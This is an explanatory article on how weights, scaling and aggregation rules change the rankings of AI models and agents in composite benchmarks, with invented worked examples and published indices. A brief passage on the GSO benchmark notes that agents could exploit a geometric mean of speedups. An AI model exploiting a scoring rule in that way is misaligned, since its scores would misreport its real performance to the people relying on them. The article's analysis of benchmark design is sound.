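# Composite benchmark scores: how weights and ceiling effects change the ranking of AI systems

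## What a composite score is and how its ranking can reverse

A composite score is a single number computed from several measurements of the same system. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations has published since 1990, is a composite score for countries. AI researchers now compute similar scores for models and for agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps using tools. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) might record how much of each task an agent finished, what the run cost, how often the agent recovered after an error and whether it broke a safety rule. A formula combines those measurements into one score per system, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. The ranking depends on the formula as well as on how the systems performed, so changing the formula alone can reverse it.

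People consult such rankings to choose between systems. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, publishes a widely used composite called the Intelligence Index, which averages results from four categories of work at 25% each. When version 5 came out in October 2026, the top three models scored 58, 57 and 55. The firm's home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, presents its comparisons as a help in picking a model and a provider. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam about how the city selects language models. They found raw scores hard to interpret, but said the scores would still incline them to take the highest-scoring model, even where another might do as well in practice and fit the city's other values better. Competition organisers rank entrants by score, as in the contest reviewed in *Results and Retrospective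 Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026). Developers can also train on a composite. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had agents run a simulated online clothing shop, then used a version of the shop's composite score as the reward for training a model, so the weights influence how that model behaves afterwards.

### The terms and the formula

A benchmark ranks policies. A policy, in the reinforcement learning sense, is a decision rule, an agent or a particular configuration of a model. A leaderboard entry seldom represents a model alone. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) lists the other components, including the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic around the model), the stopping rule and the budget. Two policies can therefore use the same model, and a policy can also work without one. The StoreBench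 leaderboard includes several scripted policies, and a hand-written heuristic named smart-triage scored 0.764, while the best model scored 0.700.

Each measurement that goes into the composite is a component metric. Components often come in different units, dollars for one and a percentage for another, so the designer first converts them to a common scale. This step is normalisation. The most widespread way to combine the results is a weighted sum, which the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who compare countries, gives in essentially this form:

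S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

S is a policy's composite score, each x is the policy's normalised score on one component, and each w is that component's nominal weight, meaning the weight written in the formula. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In StoreBench they are 0.7 for business results, 0.2 for reliability (orders shipped on time and returns handled) and 0.1 for continuity (the share of the task's working periods that the agent attended).

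Whoever builds a composite score has to choose the weights, because the arithmetic doesn't determine them. The OECD handbook treats weights as value judgements whichever method produces them, and Raghuvanshi and colleagues describe theirs as a judgement about what matters in running a store. Different users can reasonably want different weights. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets out separate indexes for several fields, such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights that reflect how often each capability comes up in that field's work.

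### Three policies, two rankings

Suppose three invented policies attempt the same tasks with a budget of $10 per task. On average, Thorough completes 80% of the work and spends $7, Balanced completes 65% and spends $4, and Frugal completes 40% and spends $1. The designer computes cost efficiency as 1 minus the share of the budget spent, so that cost is on the same scale as progress and higher is better. Thorough's $7 becomes 0.30. The last component is the recovery rate, the share of runs with an error in which the policy got back on course.

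| Policy | Task progress | Cost efficiency | Recovery rate among runs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Frugal | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Published papers use measures similar to all three columns. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, defines completion as the fraction of a task's required steps that the agent completed. Its recovery figures exclude tasks that offered no occasion for recovery. *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) reports a recovery rate and an efficiency score that discounts each recovery by the resources it used.

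Two designers might apply the weighted sum to the same nine numbers but choose different weights. The first cares most about getting the work done and sets the weights, in column order, at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second has many small tasks to run and sets them at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Policy | Score with weights 0.6/0.2/0.2 | Rank | Score with weights 0.2/0.6/0.2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.480 + 0.060 + 0.192 = 0.732 | 1 | 0.160 + 0.180 + 0.192 = 0.532 | 3 |
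| Balanced | 0.390 + 0.120 + 0.194 = 0.704 | 2 | 0.130 + 0.360 + 0.194 = 0.684 | 2 |
| Frugal | 0.240 + 0.180 + 0.196 = 0.616 | 3 | 0.080 + 0.540 + 0.196 = 0.816 | 1 |

The first designer would pick Thorough and the second Frugal, which comes last on the first designer's list. No measurement changed between the two calculations. Nobody reran a task or corrected an error; 0.4 of weight moved from progress to cost efficiency, and that was enough. (Along the way each pair of policies passes a break-even weight, at which their scores are equal.)

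A rank reversal is a change in which of two systems ranks higher, caused by a change in the scoring rule. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, recommends that evaluators try several sets of weights and flag any rank reversals. The OECD handbook gives a real example from an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Korea came fifth when all eight indicators had equal weights, but second when the weights were derived from pairwise judgements of importance. It moved ahead of the United States, Sweden and Japan because the new weights gave more than 20% each to technology exports and university enrolment, and Korea outscored each of the three countries on at least one of these.

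Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It equals the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs (assuming no ties). Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. Three policies make three pairs, and the two designers disagree about all of them, so tau is (0 − 3)/3 = −1. If only Thorough and Balanced had changed places, tau would have been (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, uses tau to compare its published ranking with the rankings that other weights would give. GPT-5.4 came first under every weighting tried.

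Splitting the gap between the two policies by component shows where the reversal comes from. Under the first weights, Thorough leads Frugal by 0.116. Progress adds 0.240 to that lead, cost efficiency subtracts 0.120, and recovery subtracts 0.004. Under the second weights, Frugal leads by 0.284. Cost efficiency adds 0.360 to Frugal's lead, progress subtracts 0.080, and recovery again favors Frugal by 0.004.

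Recovery has a weight of 20% in both formulas, the same as cost efficiency in the first. But it changes the gap between any two policies by at most 0.004, because the best and worst recovery rates differ by only 0.02. All three policies recover from nearly every error, and scores so close to the maximum have little room to differ. Removing recovery from the formulas would leave both rankings unchanged, although someone who read only the formulas would conclude that it counted for 20% of the result.

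### Which pairs can change places

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. No policy in the invented table dominates another. Thorough is better than Balanced and Frugal on progress but worse than both on the other two components. Balanced is likewise better than Frugal on progress but worse on the other two.

Dominance determines whether changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two policies. The difference between their composite scores is the sum, over all components, of the weight times the difference in scores. If one policy dominates the other, none of these terms counts against it, so no set of weights can put the dominant policy behind. The two tie only when all the weight is on components where their scores are equal. If neither dominates and their scores differ, each is ahead on at least one component, and enough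 weight on that component will put it in front.

In StoreBench, Raghuvanshi and colleagues recomputed their ranking of seven models with weights of 0.5 on business, 0.4 on reliability and 0.1 on continuity, which doubled the weight on reliability. Only one pair changed places. GPT-5.6 Sol had trailed Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.538 to 0.552 but moved ahead by 0.619 to 0.608, because Sol has the better reliability score (0.799 to 0.719) and Gemini the better business score (0.440 to 0.398). The researchers call the ranking essentially stable, and their component scores support a stronger claim. All seven models scored 1.000 on continuity, so only business and reliability can separate them. In each of the other 20 pairs, one model scores higher on both, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. Ties aside, Kendall's tau between the rankings from any two weightings therefore cannot fall below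 (20 − 1)/21, or about 0.90.

The ranking of people against models in the same study reverses more easily. Human experts averaged 0.708, just above the 0.700 of the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their lead comes from reliability, where they scored 0.944 to the model's 0.852. The model scored slightly higher on business results, 0.614 to 0.599, so a reader who cares only about the shop's profit would rank DeepSeek first.

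*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026), which tests how faithfully coding agents build games from written designs, compares nine agents under every possible weighting of its three kinds of evidence. Of the 36 pairs of agents, 30 keep the same order under every weighting, and the top three places never change. As with Sol and Gemini, the order of the other six pairs depends on the weights. In one pair, an agent is ahead on inspection of the source code, 68.4 to 61.0, but behind on how the running game behaves, 49.3 to 54.6, so putting extra weight on the source code reverses their order.

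Other rankings change much more. The main index in *Dual Exam* (2026), an evaluation of agents in four domains, counts every test item equally, so domains with more items have more influence. Weighting the four domains equally leaves GPT 6 Astra in first place but changes the order below it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rises from sixth to second, and Qwen 3.8 Max falls from fourth to sixth. Six of the 15 pairs among the top six reverse, which gives a tau of 0.2. Only 0.72 points separated second place from fourth on the main index, so small changes in score could reorder those systems.

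How much a ranking can move depends a good deal on whether its components agree. In StoreBench, the models that made money mostly also shipped on time. The components of *AgentPulse* (2026), which combines benchmark results with signs of popularity such as adoption and user sentiment, agree much less. Among the 11 agents that had scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, the most capable were closed products with no adoption that outsiders could observe, while the most widely adopted had middling benchmark scores. For these agents, a ranking on benchmark results alone correlates with SWE-bench at 0.95. The full composite, which gives benchmarks 0.35 of the weight, correlates at 0.03, and a version without benchmarks correlates at −0.33.

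Progress and cost efficiency in the invented table are also opposed, and more completely, since they put the three policies in exactly opposite orders. Some opposition is likely whenever a composite includes cost, because extra attempts can raise success but also add cost. On tau2-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents (unrelated to Kendall's tau), Huang found that counting a task as solved when any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over a single attempt. Including cost in the score changed which system ranked first.

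## Putting the components on one scale and setting their weights

In the invented comparison, recovery hardly affected the ranking despite its weight of 20%. A designer might try to fix this by stretching the recovery scores until they differ as much as the scores in the other columns. Stretching them can reverse the ranking just as changing the weights can, even though it looks like a technical adjustment.

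### Ways of scaling a component

The most common method for composite indicators, according to Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, is min-max scaling:

x = (X − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Min-max scaling converts a system's raw value X on a component metric to (X − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where the lowest and highest values come from the systems in the comparison. For a metric such as cost, where lower is better, the numerator is highest − X instead. On every component, the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1, so it doesn't matter whether cost is recorded in dollars or cents. But because the best and worst systems set the scale, a single extreme result squeezes the rest together. Min-max scaling also spreads systems over the whole range when their raw values are nearly the same. If all the systems tie, the formula divides by zero, so *The Token Efficiency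 Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) gives tied systems 0.5.

A z-score measures distance from the average instead:

z = (X − mean) / standard deviation

A z-score of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the mean. All components have the same spread after this rescaling, and every system's score affects the scale. The OECD handbook warns that extreme values get more influence on the composite because z-scores have no upper limit. Paruolo and colleagues expect the method to work less well for skewed or long-tailed data. They also point out that no linear rescaling can give all the components both the same range and the same spread.

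Min-max scores and z-scores both depend on which other policies are in the comparison. Fixed reference points avoid this. The designer chooses a lower bound L and an upper bound U in advance and computes (X − L)/(U − L). The $10 budget in the invented example is a reference point of this kind, and so are 0% and 100% for a success rate. A policy's score then stays the same when new policies enter, which makes results from different years comparable. But some metrics have no natural maximum, so the designer has to pick one. In *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which scores AI benchmarks themselves, Zhu, Wang and colleagues set the upper bound for such metrics at 1.25 times the best result so far, a factor they call an operational choice. The current leader therefore gets 80 out of 100. This bound isn't fully fixed, because it moves whenever someone sets a new record.

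Some designers divide each value by the best one. That's safe only if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured. In an OECD handbook example that combines temperature and humidity for two countries, one country's composite rises slightly from one year to the next when temperatures are in Celsius, but falls slightly when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. Elo ratings, which rank AI models from head-to-head comparisons, also have an arbitrary zero, so dividing by the top rating would cause the same problem.

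Clamping, which replaces values beyond a limit with the limit itself, can be combined with any of these methods. The Environmental Sustainability Index, for example, clamps values at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles before scaling, and the Artificial Analysis index clamps an Elo rating. Clamping keeps outliers from dominating, but it also erases real differences beyond the limit. A logarithm is a gentler option for a metric with a very wide range. Wong and colleagues take the logarithm of a ratio that varied by about three orders of magnitude between organisations. Going from 10 to 100 then counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so using a logarithm is a substantive choice about what matters.

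When the components are already percentages of comparable things, the OECD handbook advises against normalising them, because the percentages themselves are informative. For example, scaling can turn a recovery rate of 96% into a score of 0, and readers can then no longer see that the rate was high.

### Changing a scale changes a weight

Suppose policies A and B have raw values X(A) and X(B) on a component with weight w, and the scale runs over a distance R from its lower to its upper end. The component adds this much to A's lead over B:

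w × (X(A) − X(B)) / R

The lower end of the scale cancels out because it affects both policies equally. The weight w and the range R affect the ranking only through the ratio w/R, so halving the range has the same effect as doubling the weight.

In the original table, the recovery scale ran from 0 to 1. Min-max scaling stretches the 0.02 between the worst and best recovery rates to fill that whole scale, so any difference in recovery counts 50 times as much. The scaled values are 0 for Thorough, 0.5 for Balanced and 1 for Frugal. The table below shows how this and some other choices affect the composite scores when the weights stay at 0.6 for progress, 0.2 for cost efficiency and 0.2 for recovery.

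| What the designer min-max scales | Thorough | Balanced | Frugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.616 |
| Recovery only | 0.540 | 0.610 | 0.620 |
| All three components | 0.600 | 0.575 | 0.400 |
| Recovery only, after a fourth policy with a recovery rate of 0.48 joins | 0.732 | 0.706 | 0.620 |

Scaling only the recovery column reverses the order. The designer could have produced the same reversal from the unscaled table by putting about 93% of the weight on recovery, but few people would have accepted that weight if it had been stated. Scaling all three columns puts Thorough back on top, because it spreads out the progress scores too. In the last row, adding a system that recovers from fewer than half its errors widens the recovery range to 0.50. This returns the original three systems to their first order, even though their unscaled scores are the same.

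The evidence for the reversal in the second row is also very weak. If each policy had 100 runs with an error, Thorough recovered in 96 of them and Frugal in 98. Assuming the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.96 × 0.04/100 + 0.98 × 0.02/100), or about 0.024. That is larger than the 0.02 gap, so a repeat of the experiment could easily put Thorough ahead on recovery. Min-max scaling turned this gap into 0.2 points of composite score, which is more than Frugal's final lead of 0.08 over Thorough.

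Published indices show the same effect, though it is smaller. In *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues describe the choice of endpoints as an implicit weighting. They rescaled one indicator, biodiversity habitat, in the 2022 Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. The official scale ran from 0 to 1, but actual values lay between 0.252 and 0.786. Scaling to the actual values did not change the order of countries on that indicator, apart from ties due to rounding, but it moved some countries by four places in the overall ranking.

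Kelemen and colleagues' other case is the European Union's Digital Economy and Society Index, which gave a country full marks on artificial intelligence if 75% of its firms used it. The highest actual figure was Denmark's 24%. When they lowered the upper bound to 39%, each percentage point became worth nearly twice as much and Denmark overtook Finland for first place. The original bound left room for growth and allowed comparisons between years, but it also gave AI use little influence on the scores in the meantime. The AssetOpsBench competition's formula also had a mis-scaled term.

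### Nominal and effective weights

In a weighted sum, the nominal weights set the exchange rate between components. With weights of 0.6 on progress and 0.2 on cost efficiency, one point of progress makes up for three points of cost efficiency. On a budget of $10 per task, each extra percentage point of completed work is therefore worth 30 cents. Most readers instead take a weight to mean how much a component affects the result. That is the effective weight, which depends on the systems being compared as well as on the formula.

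Paruolo and colleagues describe a version of it from psychometrics, by Stanley and Wang:

effective weight = cov(wx, S) / var(S)

Here wx is the component's weighted score, S is the composite, and the variance and covariance run over the systems in the ranking. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so a component has a large effective weight if it accounts for much of the variation in the composite. Effective weights add up to 1, like nominal ones. For the three invented policies they come out as follows:

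| Component | Nominal weight | Effective weight, recovery as measured | Effective weight, recovery min-max scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 0.60 | 1.98 | −2.37 |
| Cost efficiency | 0.20 | −0.95 | 1.26 |
| Recovery | 0.20 | −0.03 | 2.11 |

In the original calculation, progress has an effective weight above 1 because cost efficiency works in the opposite direction and cancels nearly half of its effect. After min-max scaling, recovery becomes the largest positive influence on the ranking, and systems with higher progress scores tend to rank lower, even though progress has three times the nominal weight of recovery.

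Negative values make these figures hard to read as shares, which is one reason why Paruolo and colleagues prefer another measure, Pearson's correlation ratio:

importance of a component = var(E[S | x]) / var(S)

E[S | x] is the average composite score of systems that have the value x on the component. If that average changes a lot as x changes, the component is important. The ratio is the fraction by which the variance of the composite would fall, on average, if one could hold the component fixed. It lies between 0 and 1 and also works for curved relationships. For a straight line, it equals the squared correlation between the component and the composite. When components are correlated, their ratios can add up to more than 1, so they are not quite shares.

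Their opening example is a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, giving each a third of the weight. If publication scores have seven times the variance of the others and the three are uncorrelated, publications have an importance of 0.78 and the other two 0.016 each. The dean can fix this by converting all the scores to z-scores. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, then even after the conversion those two have an importance of 0.66 each and publications 0.23. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications despite their equal weights.

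Real indices show similar gaps between weight and importance. In the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, recruiters' opinions had a lower weight than citations (10% against 20%) but a higher importance (0.54 against 0.38). The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%, but all four had an importance of about 0.8, because countries that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index, some of whose parts were negatively correlated, had the opposite problem. It gave two of its five parts the same weight, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the index's variance, and fixing the other less than a tenth.

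Adjusting the weights can't always give the components their intended importance. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights this would take for five indices, treating the relationships as straight lines. Each index has exactly one solution if negative weights are allowed. In four of the five, the solution included a negative weight, so a country or university would lose points for doing better on that component. No acceptable weights could give the components of those four indices their stated importance. The Sustainable Society Index needed no negative weights, but its weights would have had to be as uneven as 0.07 and 0.41, where the published ones were 0.14 and 0.29.

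A component's influence on the composite score can differ from its weight. This is a problem if the designer tells readers that recovery "counts for 20%" of the result, but not if the designer only wants each point of progress to add 0.3 points to the score. Correlations between the components don't make that formula wrong. Estimating the correlation ratio, which measures a component's influence, also requires many systems. The indices in the study covered dozens to hundreds of countries or universities, while many AI leaderboards list ten models or fewer.

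A cruder check, suited to a score with only a few components, is to leave out one component at a time and see how far the ranking moves. Zhu and colleagues did this for their ranking of 158 benchmarks, which gives almost equal weight to how well a benchmark separates models, how far it is from saturation and how widely developers of strong models use it. Leaving out saturation moved benchmarks by 16 places on average, and leaving out use moved them by 11, so the components' influence on the ranking was less equal than their weights.

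### How near-duplicates count one ability twice

The dean's problem gets worse as two components become more alike. Suppose two of them measure the same ability a, each with some error of its own, so that x₂ = a + e₂ and x₃ = a + e₃. The weighted sum is then

S = w₁x₁ + (w₂ + w₃)a + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃

When two components measure the same ability, that ability gets the weight of both. With three equally weighted components, it gets two thirds of the total and the unrelated component gets one third. In the dean's setting, each correlated component is (1 + ρ)² times as important as the uncorrelated one, where ρ is the correlation between the pair. This ratio rises from 1 when the pair is uncorrelated to 4 when it is perfectly correlated.

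When two components measure the same ability, their independent errors partly cancel, so together they measure it more precisely than either does alone. A designer can keep this benefit without counting the ability twice by averaging the two scores first and giving the average a single weight.

A high correlation doesn't prove that two components are duplicates. The OECD handbook cites an index of firms' readiness for online business in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Someone still has to decide whether the two shares measure the same thing. AI benchmarks raise the same question, since a model that is strong on one test is often strong on others, and the Open LLM Leaderboard had some redundancy of this kind. If a coding test and a mathematics test rank today's models alike, they may still measure skills that a user values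 separately, and a future model could be good at only one.

### Equal weights and expert judgement

Most composite indicators use equal weights, often because nobody can agree on anything better. Equal weights are easy to explain and don't raise the suspicion that someone chose them to favor a particular system. They aren't neutral, though some people regard them that way. In the example of the invented policies, suppose a designer weights all components equally but adds more measures of progress, such as the share of checkpoints passed, that give the same values as the existing one. Each added measure increases the total weight on progress.

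| Equally weighted components | Thorough | Balanced | Frugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, cost efficiency, recovery | 0.687 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Two measures of progress, cost efficiency, recovery | 0.715 | 0.718 | 0.670 |
| Three measures of progress, cost efficiency, recovery | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.616 |

Each policy comes first once. The last row matches the weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 exactly, and with three measures of cost instead of progress, equal weighting would give the opposite weights, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Under equal weighting, whoever drew up the list of components therefore decides how much each aspect counts. Whoever chose the scales also affects this, since a component with a short range gets more influence. Equal weighting is still a sensible starting point for comparison, and Wong and colleagues use it as one, but a designer has to defend it like any other choice.

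Another way to set weights is to ask experts, but they tend to agree little. In *Creating Composite Indicators with DEA and Robustness Analysis* (2006), Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues report on 21 people who divided a budget of points among the eight indicators of the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index. No two proposed the same weights. The weight for university enrolment in science and engineering ranged from 0 to 30%. Nobody proposed equal weights, although the official index used them. Averaging the 21 proposals would give a usable set of weights, but it would not match any one person's proposal.

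The weights also depend on what the experts are asked. The panel members had to give more points to more important indicators, but a weighted sum uses those points as exchange rates. An expert can believe that safety is more important than cost without having a view on how many dollars a point of safety is worth. Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, is better suited to estimating exchange rates. As the OECD handbook describes it, respondents choose between whole profiles, and the analyst infers the exchange rates from their choices. For AI agents, one profile might be a cheap agent that finishes less and another an expensive one that finishes more. The method requires many respondents and many choices, and its results depend on who the respondents are. That dependence may be an advantage for an AI composite with a known group of users.

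### Weights computed from the data

Other designers calculate the weights with a formula. Zhu and colleagues use CRITIC, which gives a component more weight if it varies a lot between systems and has a low correlation with the other components. In the standard version, the analyst multiplies each component's standard deviation by the sum of (1 − correlation) over all the others, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives near-duplicate components less weight, which is an advantage over equal weighting. Zhu and colleagues also found that CRITIC made their ranking more stable than equal weights did under random noise and missing models.

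The paper presents automatic weighting as a way to eliminate subjective bias, but it can't do that entirely, because the weights depend on earlier choices. For example, the index's component on separating models counts two models as distinct only if their scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range. A threshold of 5% would have raised that component's CRITIC weight from 33% to 39%. The change made little difference to the rankings, which had a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two thresholds (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The weights at the default setting were also close to equal, at 33%, 36% and 32%.

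More fundamentally, the amount of variation between systems on a component doesn't show how much that component matters. With all three columns of the invented table min-max scaled, CRITIC gives progress a weight of about 0.50 and recovery and cost efficiency 0.25 each, which puts Balanced first. Recovery gets as much weight as cost efficiency even though the differences in recovery could be due to chance, while cost ranges from $1 to $7 per task. CRITIC doesn't account for measurement error or anyone's needs unless the analyst adds that information.

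The "benefit of the doubt" method gives up on common weights altogether. Each system gets the weights that make it look best. For system o, the analyst solves this problem:

choose weights w ≥ 0 to maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ(o), subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ(j) ≤ 1 for every system j

The constraint prevents any system from scoring above 1 with the weights chosen for o. A system scores exactly 1 if some set of weights puts it first or ties it for first. Cherchye and colleagues recommend the method for comparing countries with different priorities, because a government has little reason to object to weights that maximize its own score. Multiplying a column by a constant doesn't change the scores, because the chosen weight is divided by the same constant.

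This method couldn't rank the three invented policies, because all of them would score 1. Thorough would do so with all the weight on progress, Frugal with all of it on cost efficiency, and Balanced with 0.6 on progress and 0.4 on cost efficiency, before rescaling to meet the constraint. The method can also put all of a system's weight on its best component, so that its other results don't count. Cherchye and colleagues therefore limit the share of the total that each component may contribute, and they suggest taking the limits from the range of expert opinion. The limits then reflect the disagreement among the 21 panel members, which an average would hide.

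### Thirty-nine organisations under three methods

Wong and colleagues tried both approaches on real AI usage. Their index scores how efficiently organisations use tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge. They grouped records from 75 developer accounts into 39 organisations and computed three metrics for each organisation. The cache hit rate is the share of input that an organisation could reuse from earlier requests at a lower price. The cache amortisation ratio is the number of times it reads stored input for each time it writes some. The premium model share is the proportion of tokens that went to the most expensive third of models, and a lower share is better.

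They min-max scaled all three and ranked the organisations with equal weights, with standard benefit of the doubt, and with a robust version of benefit of the doubt. The robust version reduces the influence of unusual peers by comparing each organisation with 500 random samples of 15 peers and averaging the results.

| Pair of methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Equal weights and standard benefit of the doubt | 0.14 |
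| Equal weights and the robust version | 0.54 |
| Standard benefit of the doubt and the robust version | 0.77 |

An organisation's rank under equal weights barely predicts its rank under the standard benefit-of-the-doubt method (correlation 0.14). Org 23 ranked 34th with equal weights, second with the standard method and tenth with the robust one. It relied heavily on premium models, but its cache hit rate was close to the best, so it rose sharply when the method could put most of the weight on caching. Org 27 ranked eighth, 32nd and eighth under the same three methods.

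As in AgentPulse, the components give different rankings. Organisations with good cache hit rates tended to do worse on the other two metrics, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.30, so the overall ranking depends heavily on which metric gets the most weight. Seven organisations also tied with a perfect score under the standard method, several of them by putting nearly all their weight on one metric. The robust version can separate those at the top, but its published scores are capped at 100, and 36 of the 39 organisations scored above 90.

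Wong and colleagues say they have no independent measure of efficiency to check any of the three rankings against. A manager with fixed prices and a fixed workload probably shouldn't use benefit of the doubt to decide what to buy, because they have one set of priorities and would want to apply it to every option. The method is better at showing that an organisation has no strong point. For example, Org 33 came last in the robust ranking even with the weights that suited it best.

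### Weights as incentives

Weights also influence which systems get built, because developers who care about a score work on whatever raises it with the least effort. This influence is direct when a composite serves as a training reward, as in StoreBench. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) argue that public benchmarks influence development too, and they use a model from economics to examine which weights would be best in that case.

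In the model, a benchmark designer announces the weights and an AI lab then decides how much to spend on different kinds of training. The lab wants a high score but dislikes risk, and training results are partly a matter of luck. The designer wants the improvements that are most valuable to society, after subtracting the lab's costs and the burden of risk. For a single test item, the best weight is

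v = w × m / (m + rs)

where w is the social value of improving on the item, m is how easily the lab can improve on it, s is the variance due to luck and r is the lab's aversion to risk. If results are precise or the lab doesn't mind risk, rs is close to zero and the weight should equal the social value. If rs equals m, the weight should be half of that. With many items, the formula becomes v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, in which the matrices M and Σ also record which items improve together and whose errors are related. Equal weights are optimal only in special cases, for example when all items are equally valuable and noise plays no role.

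Haupt and colleagues compared ways of improving language models on items from a collection of standard tests. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve on 50.3% of the items, reinforcement learning on 35.4%, and more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) on 14.3%. Items in the pretraining group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those in the fine-tuning group. They conclude that a plain average steers labs towards items that fine-tuning can fix and away from abilities that need more pretraining.

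That conclusion comes from the model and the cost estimates, since the study didn't observe any lab changing its plans. The cost estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters and the noise estimates from models with 410 million, both far smaller than current frontier systems. The measure of social value is based on surveys of what workers want from AI, which leave out consumers, students and safety. The single-item formula gives less weight to an item that is hard to improve, unless society values it more. So it wouldn't push labs back towards pretraining unless someone first judged that the neglected abilities are worth the extra cost.

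## Choosing the rule that combines the components

A weighted sum lets strengths offset weaknesses at a fixed rate, which is reasonable for some components. Someone paying for an agent might accept one that finishes slightly less work if it costs much less. But few people would accept a driving policy that leaves the road more often in exchange for a smoother ride. Other rules allow less or more offsetting, so they can produce different winners from the same scores.

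### How far a strength can offset a weakness

Two of the invented policies, Balanced and Frugal, illustrate the difference. Balanced scores 0.65 on progress, 0.60 on cost efficiency and 0.97 on recovery, and Frugal scores 0.40, 0.90 and 0.98. The three components have equal weight here. The last column shows the cost efficiency Balanced would need to keep the same combined score if its progress fell to Frugal's 0.40.

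| Rule | Balanced | Frugal | Winner | Cost efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.740 | 0.760 | Frugal | 0.85 |
| Geometric mean | 0.723 | 0.707 | Balanced | 0.975 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.708 | 0.648 | Balanced | 1.42 (impossible) |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.40 | Balanced | No value is enough |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.90 | Frugal | 0.65 |
| Mean win rate | 0.33 | 0.67 | Frugal | Depends on the rivals |
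| Arithmetic mean, with a gate at 0.50 progress | 0.740 | 0 | Balanced | No value is enough |

With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one component offsets a point lost on any other. With the geometric mean, (x₁x₂…xₙ)^(1/n), doubling one component offsets halving another, and a zero on any component makes the whole score zero. The geometric mean is therefore a poor match for min-max scaling, which gives the worst system on each component a 0. Thorough and Frugal are each the worst on some component, so both would score 0 overall.

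The harmonic mean, n/(1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ), penalizes a low component more than the geometric mean does, and it can never exceed n times the weakest component. A policy with 0.01 on one component and perfect scores on two others gets 0.67 from the arithmetic mean, 0.22 from the geometric mean and 0.03 from the harmonic mean. The minimum allows no offsetting, which suits a process that fails if any one step fails. Its drawback is that improving any component except the weakest does not raise the score.

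The median, by contrast, depends only on the middle value, so Frugal's median would still be 0.90 even if its progress dropped to zero.

Mean win rate is the share of the other systems that a system beats on a component, averaged over the components. The size of a win doesn't matter, so Frugal's lead of 0.01 on recovery counts as much as its lead of 0.30 on cost efficiency. The result also depends on which other systems are compared. Suppose we add two policies that finish 50% and 55% of the work but score below both Balanced and Frugal on the other two components. Balanced now wins seven of its nine comparisons and Frugal wins six, so Balanced moves ahead of Frugal although neither policy's scores have changed.

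A gate expresses a requirement. In the table, it multiplies the arithmetic mean by 1 if a policy finishes at least half the work and by 0 otherwise. Policies that meet this threshold keep their order relative to one another, and all others score 0 regardless of their other components.

As with the choice of weights, no choice among these rules can put a dominated policy ahead of the one that dominates it.

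### A few tasks can decide a harmonic mean

The same choice arises when a benchmark combines results from many tasks. It matters a lot in two benchmarks that test whether coding agents can make existing software run faster without changing what it computes.

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, set 102 tasks and time each patch on several tests. Within a task they take the harmonic mean of the speedups, because agents could exploit a geometric mean. Suppose a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of 1,000 and 0.1 is 10, but the harmonic mean is only 0.2. If both tests originally took one second, they now take 0.001 and 10 seconds, so running both takes five times as long, which matches the harmonic mean. Shetty and colleagues also considered a geometric mean with a penalty for uneven speedups, but rejected it because a large gain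 on a minor test would then lower the score.

GSO counts a patch as a success only if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the speed of a human expert's patch. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks with a success. This score is easy to interpret, but it treats a correct patch at 90% of the expert's speed the same as one that breaks the program. In the original experiments, Claude 4 wrote correct patches for 70% of the tasks but succeeded on fewer than 5%.

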